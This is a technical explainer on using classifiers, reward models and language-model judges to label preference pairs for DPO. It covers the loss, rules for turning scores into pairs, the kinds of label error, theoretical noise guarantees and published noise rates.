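# Labelling preference pairs with classifiers, and how label quality affects direct preference optimisation

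## How a classifier's scores become training pairs for DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between texts. Each training example consists of a prompt, two completions (texts that a language model wrote in response to the prompt) and a label showing which is better. Training raises the probability of the completion labelled as better, relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a more direct way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use human comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores the overall quality of any completion with a single number. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write completions that score highly. DPO is simpler to run because it needs only the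 comparisons and a single loss function.

In the original outline, people do the marking, but the method works the same way if the labeller, meaning whatever decides which completion wins, is a program. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, writes that most of the popular datasets for this kind of training now hold synthetic preferences, in which a strong language model rates the outputs of other models. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese models, each trained on roughly 150,000 DPO pairs that another language model had scored. Cost is a large part of the reason. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that extra completions are cheap to generate but expensive for people to judge. A developer who wants a less toxic model, and who already has a toxicity classifier from a content-moderation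 project, has a labeller at almost no cost, though its labels may not be good enough.

Each record in the training file contains only a prompt, a chosen completion and a rejected completion. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, gives an example whose prompt is "The sky is", whose chosen completion is "blue." and whose rejected completion is "green." The record has no field for a score, or for who or what made the choice.

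### The loss

DPO rests on a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every completion $y$ of a prompt $x$ has some hidden quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one completion beating another depends on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

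The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two completions with equal rewards each win half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the completion with the higher reward has about a 73% chance of winning, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. The completion with the lower reward can therefore still win, and is most likely to when the rewards are close. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every completion of a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

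RLHF looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ (the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$) that earns the highest average reward after a penalty. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy's starting point. This problem has a known solution. The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each completion, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

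$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible completion of the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues get round it by solving the equation for the reward. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which the best policy raises or lowers the reference model's probability for $y$. Then

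$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both completions in a pair share a prompt, so the term drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. That leaves a formula for the probability of a preference that contains only the policy and the reference model, and DPO looks for the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred completion and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one, the loss is

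$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big]$$

$$m_\theta = \beta\big(\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Here, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is $\rho^*(y)$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the best policy. The margin $m_\theta$ measures the policy's preference within the pair relative to the reference model's. The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word-pieces that the model generates one at a time. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and the LLM-jp-4 models were also trained with 0.5.

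The loss falls as the policy favours the chosen completion over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen completion by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 15. The margin is then $0.1 \times (5 + 15) = 2$ and the loss on that pair is 0.13. If the labeller had marked the pair the other way round, the same policy would have a margin of −2 and a loss of 2.13.

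The DPO loss depends on the chosen completion's probability relative to the rejected one's, so it can fall while the chosen completion becomes less probable, provided the rejected one falls further. Lambert reports that in practice both tend to fall. Hugging Face likewise describes the usual effect as suppressing the rejected text more than promoting the chosen one. A label therefore trains the policy on every difference between the rejected text and the preferred one, rather than on the preferred text as a good example in itself.

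### What can stand in for a person

The simplest automatic labeller is an off-the-shelf classifier that measures one attribute, trained for another purpose and used unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues used a public sentiment classifier to label pairs in their controlled experiment on film reviews. Its output is the probability that a text is positive. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used a public toxicity classifier that scores each text from 0 to 1. Both classifiers are built on RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than current chat models, so scoring a few hundred thousand completions takes little compute.

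People usually train such a classifier to sort texts into two classes, such as positive and negative or toxic and non-toxic. But DPO training pairs depend on which of two texts scores higher, and often both texts are in the same class. A classifier can be excellent at separating positive reviews from negative ones and still be poor at judging which of two positive reviews is more positive.

Reward models are better suited to labelling pairs than single-attribute classifiers, because they aim at overall quality and are trained on comparisons. The training typically uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so the difference between two scores can be converted directly into the odds that one completion is preferred. *BEACON* (2025), a study of when to stop sampling further answers, uses the Skywork reward model to rank completions for DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses another reward model,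 FsfairX, to check the existing labels in public DPO datasets by scoring the chosen and rejected completions.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers its layers pass along while it writes, instead of the text. Wehner and Fritz built theirs by logistic regression on layer 20 of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, after averaging the activations over all the tokens of a completion. They trained each probe on 500 examples. A probe might detect things the words conceal, especially deception. Toxicity is easy to see in the words, and Wehner and Fritz did not expect the probe to beat the ordinary classifier at detecting it; they chose toxicity as a proof of concept. The probe's training labels also came from the toxicity classifier, with 0.5 as the cut-off, so the probe could inherit the classifier's blind spots.

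The remaining option is to give a general-purpose language model written grading instructions and use it as a judge. The LLM-jp-4 developers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to grade most completions for helpfulness on a whole-number scale from 1 to 10 and answers to safety prompts from 1 to 5. With so few possible grades, ties are common. A judge can also compare both completions and name the better one, as in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), where one language model supplies the labels and a different one evaluates the result. Using separate models is sensible because a judge that grades a policy trained on its own labels will give the policy higher grades for learning the judge's quirks. Naming a winner gives no score gap, which is the difference between the labeller's scores for the two completions, so a developer cannot later use the gap to discard close calls.

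Some recipes skip scoring and assume that the larger of two models writes the better completion. According to Lambert, the preference pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two openly documented models, take the chosen completion from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

### From scores to pairs

A person who compares texts two at a time produces pairs directly, but a classifier scores each text separately, so somebody has to pick a rule for turning the scores into pairs. For example, a language model might continue the opening of a film review four times, and a sentiment classifier might score continuations A, B, C and D at 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.05 for being positive. The four continuations make six pairs, and the higher-scoring text in each pair becomes the chosen completion.

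| Chosen | Rejected | Score gap | Every pair | Highest against lowest | Minimum gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.98) | B (0.95) | 0.03 | kept | dropped | dropped |
| A (0.98) | C (0.40) | 0.58 | kept | dropped | kept |
| A (0.98) | D (0.05) | 0.93 | kept | kept | kept |
| B (0.95) | C (0.40) | 0.55 | kept | dropped | kept |
| B (0.95) | D (0.05) | 0.90 | kept | dropped | kept |
| C (0.40) | D (0.05) | 0.35 | kept | dropped | kept |

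Keeping every pair gives the most data, with $k(k-1)/2$ pairs from $k$ completions. Rafailov and colleagues took all six pairs from each set of four completions. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on small models that transcribe scanned documents, starts from all ten pairs among five responses, which gave 237,260 candidate pairs in total. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picks seven completions at set points of the reward distribution, from lowest to highest, and gets 21 pairs per prompt. A classifier needs only sixteen scores to label all 120 pairs among sixteen completions, while a person working pair by pair would have to make 120 comparisons.

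The 120 pairs built from sixteen scores are not 120 independent pieces of evidence, because one wrong score can mislabel several pairs. If C is actually the warmest of the four reviews but the classifier scored it too low, A–C and B–C both have the wrong review marked as chosen. Keeping every pair also puts the same text on both sides. C is rejected against A and B but chosen against D, because "chosen" only means better than the other text in that pair.

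Pairing the highest-scoring completion with the lowest avoids this by taking only one pair per prompt, here A–D, with a gap of 0.93. Wehner and Fritz did this with five completions for each of 10,000 prompts, making the least toxic the chosen completion and the most toxic the rejected one. *BEACON* includes a version of the rule with sixteen completions. One concern is that the rule is relative, so a prompt whose four completions all scored between 0.95 and 0.98 would still produce a pair, with a gap of 0.03. The sixteen-completion version drops a prompt only when all the scores are identical. Another concern is that extreme scores are more likely to be mistakes. A completion that the classifier wrongly gives a very high score is more likely than the others to rank highest, and the chance of getting such a completion grows with the number sampled.

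A minimum gap deals with the first of these complaints. A minimum of 0.3 drops only one of the six pairs, A–B. Developers often combine a minimum gap with another rule. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt, paired the highest-graded with the lowest-graded, and kept the pair only if the gap was at least 2 points and the top grade was above 6. (When several responses shared the lowest grade, they drew up to two of them at random as rejected completions, so one prompt could give two pairs.) For safety prompts, the gap had to be at least 1 and the top grade above 3. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), on training add-on weights that make a model describe behaviours it has learned, lists every pair in which the chosen description scores at least 7 out of 10 and leads by at least 2.

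These floors on the chosen score exclude pairs whose chosen completion scores poorly, which a minimum gap alone cannot do. C–D passes the 0.3 test, but the classifier gives its chosen completion a less than 50% probability of being positive. A floor of 0.5 would remove this pair and leave four. *DharmaOCR* has the most elaborate scheme of this kind, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. It discards a pair if both responses score below 800, on the ground that neither is worth imitating. The gap must be at least 200 if the better response scores 900 or more, and at least 400 if it scores between 800 and 900.

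None of these thresholds carries over from one labeller to another, because the size of a gap depends on the scale of the scores. On the probability scale, the gap between A and B is about a twelfth of the gap between C and D (0.03 against 0.35). In log-odds, which many classifiers compute internally, it is more than a third (0.95 against 2.54). The completions have the same order on both scales, so rules that use only the order produce identical pairs, but a rule that requires a minimum gap can produce different ones.

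The scores are dropped after pairing. The file records that A beat B and that A beat D in the same format, although the first gap was 0.03 and the second was 0.93. A label that names only the winner is called a hard label. Lambert lists equal weighting of every pair among the known weaknesses of DPO, although richer labels exist. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same point about image generators, where the order of the scores is kept but the distance between them is lost. Two pairs can still affect the policy by different amounts, but the difference comes from the policy's current margins, not from anything the labeller measured. Requiring a minimum gap restores a little of the lost information, because a pair is included only if its scores are far enough apart.

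The alternative is a soft label, which records the probability $q$ that the chosen completion really is the better one. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), on whose preferences to collect when people disagree, uses this form of the loss for a single pair:

$$-\big[\,q \log \sigma(m_\theta) + (1-q) \log \sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big]$$

With $q = 1$ the second term vanishes and the ordinary DPO loss returns. A hard label is thus a claim of certainty, whether or not the labeller was certain. For illustration, treat the classifier's log-odds as Bradley-Terry rewards. Then A–D gets a $q$ of 0.999, which hardly differs from a hard label, and A–B gets 0.72. Rounding 0.72 up to 1 is what the ordinary file format does to every close call. (The conversion assumes that log-odds of being positive behave like strength of preference, and nobody trained the classifier to make that true.)

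### Three ways a label can be poor

The classifier may rank a pair in the wrong order. Suppose B is sarcastic, with extravagant praise for a film the reviewer plainly hated, and the classifier scored the praise as sincere. The label on B–C is then reversed. A minimum gap doesn't filter out this pair, because the classifier was confident and the gap of 0.55 exceeds the 0.3 threshold. The noise rate is the share of pairs whose labels are wrong by some trusted standard, such as the judgments of careful human readers. Two labellers with the same noise rate can still do different kinds of damage. Random errors occur regardless of what the texts contain, while systematic errors follow a feature of the text, as they would if the classifier misread sarcasm every time, and a policy can learn that feature.

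There may be no real difference between the completions. A–B is a near tie, a pair whose gap is too small to say reliably which text is better, and readers might well split evenly on it. It is odd to call the label on such a pair wrong, since there is no right answer. But the hard label still marks A as better, and the loss still pushes the policy from B towards A, along whatever differs between them, such as a turn of phrase, a paragraph break or twenty extra words. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats this problem, which it calls distinguishability, separately from noise, and many of the modified losses it catalogues are designed to give such pairs less weight. A minimum gap does help with near ties, to the extent that the gap tracks a real difference.

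The classifier may also order a pair correctly, but for an attribute that nobody meant to train. Suppose the developer wanted better film reviews and used a sentiment classifier because one was available. A is gushing and empty, C is thoughtful and mixed, and the classifier correctly scores A as more positive. The noise rate, measured against human judgements of sentiment, could be zero while the policy learns to gush. General-purpose labellers have the same problem, though less obviously. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, when simply told to pick the better summary, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they changed the instruction to ask for concision as well. Lambert describes a second bias, towards text that resembles the judge's own. Pairs whose completions come from different writers, which *DCRM* (2025) treats as a separate category of preference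 data, are especially vulnerable because any habit that distinguishes the writers can correlate with the label.

Widening the gap doesn't help, and may make the problem worse if the unwanted attribute causes the difference in scores. The LLM-jp-4 developers already required a minimum gap and a minimum score for the chosen completion, and instructed their judge not to penalise differences in reasoning length. They still added a filter that removed any pair where one completion had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The filter could work because they knew beforehand to check length.

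## What the DPO loss does with a wrong label or a near tie

Training changes the policy's parameters step by step, each time in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The gradient of the loss gives that direction. For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

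Training moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the log-probability of the chosen completion and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which lies between 0 and 1, scales the pair's gradient. It equals the probability, implied by the policy's current margin, that the rejected completion is better.

At the start of training every margin is 0, so every pair has a weight of 1/2. A pair that the classifier scored at 0.51 and 0.49 pushes with the same weight as one that it scored at 0.99 and 0.01. (The two pairs can still move the parameters by different amounts, because the bracket depends on the texts.)

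As the margins diverge during training, pairs with lower margins get higher weights. A pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12, and one with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues regard this as a strength of DPO, since training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong, and a version without the weight made their language model degenerate. But the formula weights a mislabelled pair in the same way as a correctly labelled one that the policy hasn't learned yet. Suppose the classifier mistook a sarcastic review for a sincere one and marked it as chosen, while the policy has learned from other pairs to favour the rejected, sincere review. The mislabelled pair then has a negative margin, so its weight rises. At a margin of −2, its weight is about seven times that of a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 2.

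Near ties gain a larger share of the total weight during training. If the chosen texts don't differ consistently from the rejected ones, the margins on these pairs stay close to 0, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports for a translation run. The weights of near ties therefore stay near 1/2 while those of clear pairs shrink. In a dataset that is half clear pairs and half ties, the ties supply half of the total weight at the start and about four-fifths once the clear pairs reach a margin of 2.

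### Where the margin settles

A wrong label pushes harder as the policy moves away from it, so contradictory labels eventually balance. To see where, imagine that the labeller judges the same pair many times and favours the first completion with probability $g$. With $m$ now standing for the policy's margin in favour of that first completion, the average loss is the soft-label loss given earlier, with $g$ in place of $q$. Its slope with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - g$, which is zero when $\sigma(m) = g$. The ideal margin is therefore

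$$m^* = \log \frac{g}{1-g}$$

Chen and colleagues give the margin as $\beta \log(g/(1-g))$, but the factor of $\beta$ appears to be a mistake. Their formula for the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of the two probabilities by $(g/(1-g))^{1/\beta}$. The margin is $\beta$ times the logarithm of that multiplier, so the two $\beta$s cancel, as they do in the derivation in their appendix. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, which concerns ties, because the logarithm is 0 at $g = 0.5$. Away from ties, the error can be large. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $g$ at 0.8, the printed formula gives a margin of 0.14 instead of 1.39.

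The simplest case is a set of clear pairs, on which every careful reader would agree, with some share of the labels flipped at random. If the noise rate is $\varepsilon$, then $g = 1 - \varepsilon$. The last two columns of the table express the margin as the factor by which the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the better completion rather than the worse one.

| Noise rate | Ideal margin | Change in odds, β = 0.1 | Change in odds, β = 0.5 |
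|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | about 3.5 billion | 81 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | about 1 million | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | about 58 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At a noise rate of 0.2, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by four to one. At a margin of 1.39, each correct label has a weight of 0.2 and each wrong one a weight of 0.8, so their total gradients cancel and the margin stops changing. Random noise at a rate below 0.5 weakens the learned preference but does not reverse it. Even at 0.4, the ideal policy shifts towards the better response, and with a small $\beta$ the shift is large.

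But random label noise weakens clear preferences proportionally more than faint ones. In the previous section's film-review examples, the classifier scored pair A–D 0.98 and 0.05, and pair A–B 0.98 and 0.95. If we treat the classifier's log-odds as true rewards, the ideal margins without noise are 6.84 for A–D and 0.95 for A–B. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random cuts them to 1.38 and 0.54, so the A–D margin falls from about seven times the A–B margin to about two and a half times. Lowering $\beta$ makes the policy depart further from the reference model on both pairs, but it can't restore the original ratio between the margins.

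### Labels that never vary

So far we have assumed many labels on one pair. An off-the-shelf classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so relabelling A and B produces the same winner. Then $g$ is exactly 1 or 0, and no finite margin minimises the loss.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) base their main criticism of DPO on the case where one completion always beats another. The Bradley-Terry formula can only produce a probability of 1 if the difference between the two rewards is infinite. With an infinite difference, the formula for the best policy gives the losing completion a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model no longer restrains the policy. The penalty weakens gradually as the preferences get closer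 to certainty.

This can happen even when the preferences aren't certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a completion that people prefer 80% of the time. With only a few labels, all of them may agree, and DPO then has the same optimum as if the preference were universal. Three independent labels would all favour the better completion about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). A classifier supplies only one label per pair, so there can be no disagreement. For that pair considered alone, the optimal policy never writes the rejected completion, even if the label is wrong and that completion is better, or if it is nearly as good as the other.

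They trace the problem to the scale on which DPO measures preference. DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. On that scale, going from a 50% chance of winning to 73% counts as much as going from 98% to 99.3%, so making a near-certain preference more certain always improves the objective. They also suggest why RLHF might be less affected. Its reward model trains on the same labels but in practice underfits them, partly because developers regularise it, so its rewards stay finite and the penalty can still counterbalance them. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

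Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. In the common form of the loss, each pair contributes $(m_\theta - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$. Averaging over labels as before gives an ideal margin of $g - \tfrac{1}{2}$. This is 0.5 instead of infinity for a pair whose label never varies, and 0.3 for a pair with $g = 0.8$. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports that in a synthetic experiment on IPO, DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. The experiment was a bandit problem, in which the policy chooses among a few fixed actions, so it illustrates the argument more than it measures the risk of overfitting in a language model.

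The argument also describes the result of unlimited training, which no real run reaches. The weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ falls as the margin grows, to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so a pair that the policy has already learned contributes very little to the gradient. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can limit the overfitting. For ordinary fine-tuning, the infinite optimum is best read as the direction in which the loss keeps pushing the margin.

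### When errors cancel across pairs

One set of parameters produces all the margins, so what the policy learns from one pair affects the others. If each pair had its own separate margin, a single wrong label would push that margin in the wrong direction. Suppose instead that 1,000 pairs each set a thoughtful review against a careless one, and the classifier mislabels 200 at random, so nothing in the texts distinguishes those 200 from the rest. Then 800 pairs push the policy towards thoughtful reviews and 200 push it away. If the policy responds only to that shared feature, its margin settles near 1.39, as it would if one pair were labelled repeatedly with the same error rate.

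The cancellation therefore depends on generalisation. A large model can also memorise particular pairs, and to the extent that it does, it learns each wrong label with no other label on that pair to offset it. How much the model generalises or memorises depends on the model itself, the number of passes over the data and how much the pairs have in common, as well as on the loss.

Systematic errors don't cancel even with perfect generalisation. Suppose the noise rate is still 0.2, but the 200 mislabelled pairs are exactly those in which one review is sarcastic. A policy that can recognise sarcasm can separate these pairs from the 800 correctly labelled ones. The loss pulls the margin the wrong way on every sarcastic pair, with no correctly labelled sarcastic pairs to oppose it. Ten times as much data would contain 2,000 sarcastic pairs, all still mislabelled. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO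 and RLHF* (2026), which proposes a loss that follows the recorded preferences more strictly, warns that this loss may amplify biases in the training data, and adds that the same concern applies to DPO, IPO and RLHF.

Labels on near ties can also be either random or systematic. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) treats pairs without a clear human preference as having a reward difference of zero, and criticises DPO for assuming that every label is certain. If the labels on such pairs are random, their effects cancel and the shared margin stays near 0. Chen and colleagues point out that this can restrain the policy, since a pair with a true preference of 50% has an ideal margin of 0, which keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities the same as in the reference model. A classifier's labels aren't random, however. If it adds 0.01 to the score of reviews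 with exclamation marks, that difference will decide many of the closest pairs, and thousands of individually meaningless labels will together teach the policy to use exclamation marks.

### Guarantees under random noise

Two theoretical papers formalise the argument that label errors cancel out, under assumptions that rule out systematic errors. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that each label then flips independently with the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half. It also assumes that the developer knows $\varepsilon$, but proposes tuning it by cross-validation in practice. The main result requires a simplified, log-linear policy, in which the features of each text are fixed and training adjusts only a final layer of $d$ weights. It also requires the starting model to produce completions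 varied enough to cover the features that matter.

With $n$ pairs, and enough variety in the sampled features, the gap in average reward between the trained policy and the best one is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The noise rate $\varepsilon$ appears only in the first factor of the bound, so a developer needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to keep the same bound as with clean labels. That is about 1.6 times as many at a noise rate of 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2, and 25 times at 0.4. These figures compare upper limits, so they are a better guide to how fast the number of pairs needed can grow with noise than to how many a given project should collect. For policies with a full neural network, the bound also contains a term that doesn't shrink with more pairs.

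The guarantee under noise applies to a corrected loss, which uses the known flip rate to remove the average effect of the flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove the bound for ordinary DPO only when the labels are clean. The correction matters because flips shrink the ideal margin under the ordinary loss, and more data with the same noise rate only brings the policy closer to that smaller margin.

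Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, do cover the ordinary DPO loss, as well as IPO and SLiC. They study the easier question of how often the trained policy's margin has the wrong sign (or is exactly 0) on new, correctly labelled pairs. They consider two kinds of noise. In the first, every label flips with the same probability. In the second, the labeller picks the better completion with probability $\sigma(\Delta r/\omega)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in reward and $\omega$ measures uncertainty, so most mistakes fall on near ties. With a reward difference of 1, the labeller is right 73% of the time when $\omega$ is 1 and 55% of the time when it is 5.

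The data in Im and Li's theorem are much simpler than a set of film reviews. Each prompt is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the points cluster around two directions. The choice is always between the same two single-token answers, one right for the first cluster and the other for the second. Im and Li checked part of these assumptions on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using Anthropic's persona datasets. The lengths of the model's internal representations varied by less than 1%, and their average cosine similarity to the mean of their group was 0.96, where 1 is perfect alignment. The theorem also covers only the early part of training, before the loss has moved far from its starting value.

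Within that setting, the result is encouraging. With $N$ training pairs, a noise rate no higher than

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

leaves the share of wrongly ordered new pairs, with high probability, below a constant times $e^{-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))}$. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the representation and $\gamma$ measures how tightly the clusters hold together. (The two directions must also be far enough apart.) The second expression doesn't contain the noise rate. Noise below the threshold leaves the bound unchanged, and the threshold approaches one half as the dataset grows. At exactly one half the labels carry no information, and the expected share of errors is one half as well.

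The exponential depends strongly on how tight the clusters are. With 4,096 dimensions, the size that Im and Li give for Llama, it is about 0.02 when $\gamma$ is 0.1 and about 0.0000003 when $\gamma$ is 0.2. Loose clusters, which reflect messier preferences, also lower the noise threshold, so the policy needs more pairs to tolerate the same label noise.

The two papers are consistent because they measure different things. Im and Li consider only the sign of the margin, and random label flips at a rate below one half don't change the sign of the ideal margin. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the loss of reward, which also depends on the size of the margin, and flips do change its size. Both papers assume that the labels are correct more often than not on every kind of pair. A classifier that misreads sarcasm every time breaks that assumption, so neither guarantee applies to it, however low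 its overall noise rate.

### Similar scores and similar wording

In a near tie, the labeller gives two completions similar scores, but the completions may have hardly a word in common. Completions with similar wording can also get very different scores. A good sentiment classifier will score "I would watch it again" and "I would never watch it again" far apart, although they differ by one word. Such a pair has a large score gap and a correct label, but it can still cause problems in DPO training.

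When two completions begin with the same words, those words contribute equally to both terms in the gradient's bracket and cancel exactly. The update then comes from the first word that differs and the words after it.

The loss can fall while both completions become less probable, but only if some other text becomes more probable. A language model computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary by comparing its internal state with that token's vector. To widen the gap between the chosen and the rejected token, training moves the state along the difference between their two vectors. If the vectors are similar, their difference may have little to do with either token and may match an unrelated token's vector better.

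Suppose the chosen and rejected tokens each start with a probability of 0.40 and an unrelated token with 0.20. A few updates raise the chosen token's raw score by 0.5, leave the rejected token's unchanged, and raise the unrelated token's by 2. The probabilities become 0.26, 0.16 and 0.58. The loss has gone down because the chosen token is now more likely than the rejected one, but both are less likely than before, and the most likely token is one that wasn't in the labelled pair.

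Razin and co-authors have studied this kind of fall in the chosen completion's probability, which they call likelihood displacement. A more accurate labeller wouldn't prevent it here, because the label was already right. Requiring a minimum score gap wouldn't help either, because this pair would meet it. To find such pairs, a developer has to compare the text of the two completions.

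## Measurements of how often automatic labels are wrong

Every guarantee in the previous section depends on the noise rate. A developer can estimate it without training anything by running the labeller on pairs that already have a trusted answer and counting the mistakes. The trusted answer can be a person's preference or a verified fact, and a labeller can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

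### Noise rates reported up to 2024

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) gathered published noise rates as background to an experiment in which they deliberately corrupted labels. They counted a preference as noisy if it disagreed with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice.

| Labeller | Material | Noise rate |
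|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 19–37% |
| Prompted language model | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| Prompted language model | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| Prompted language model | TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 22% |
| Prompted language model | Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | roughly 30% |
| Prompted language model | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | over 41% |
| Reward model | TL;DR | 21.3–27% |
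| Reward model | Stanford Human Preferences | 26.3% |
| Reward model | WebGPT | 34.8% |
| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 35.5–36.8% |

Gao and colleagues credit the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena figures to Zheng and colleagues (2023), the Meta figures to Touvron and colleagues (2023), and the Stanford Human Preferences and WebGPT figures to Cui and colleagues (2023). The other rates for prompted models come from Lee and colleagues (2024), and the reward models' rates on TL;DR come from Zhao and colleagues (2023) and Munos and colleagues (2023). A noise rate of 41% is only 9 percentage points better than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time.

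Gao and colleagues attribute the top row to crowd workers, but *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes MT-Bench's human labels as expert judgements. If that is right, the 19–37% is probably the rate at which experts disagreed with one another rather than an error rate. Ties may also explain some of the width of the ranges. Zheng and colleagues reported a version of agreement that excludes pairs people called a tie, and almost any labeller scores higher when the closest pairs are removed.

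### Reward models and judges in 2025 and 2026

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests labellers against right and wrong answers instead of people's tastes. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real users. In five of its six domains, the labeller must give its highest score to the one right completion among four, so guessing gets 25%. The standard for a right completion depends on the domain. A program checks whether a completion obeys an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". Malik and colleagues verified every maths example by hand. For factual accuracy, they accepted a completion as right or wrong only when two language models agreed, so that part of the standard is automatic too.

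The best scorer in their results, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It got 98.4% at telling responsive answers from off-topic ones, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. A model fails a prompt if even one wrong completion outscores the right one, so subtracting these scores from 100% doesn't give the noise rate on pairs. It failed 33.7% of the instruction prompts, and each failed prompt contains one, two or three wrongly ordered pairs out of three, so the noise rate across all the instruction pairs is between 11% and 34%.

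Reward models do worse at predicting what people prefer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a benchmark called PPE, part of which consists of people's choices between two completions, so guessing gets 50%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares about twenty labellers on that part, taking many of the scores from a 2025 paper. The best reached 70.6%, and most of the others fell between 57% and 65%. The reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B got 76.7% on RewardBench 2 but only 52.3% on PPE's human preferences. FsfairX, which *When Data is the Algorithm* used to check the labels in public DPO datasets, matched people on 63.1% of pairs, so its disagreement with a human label is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

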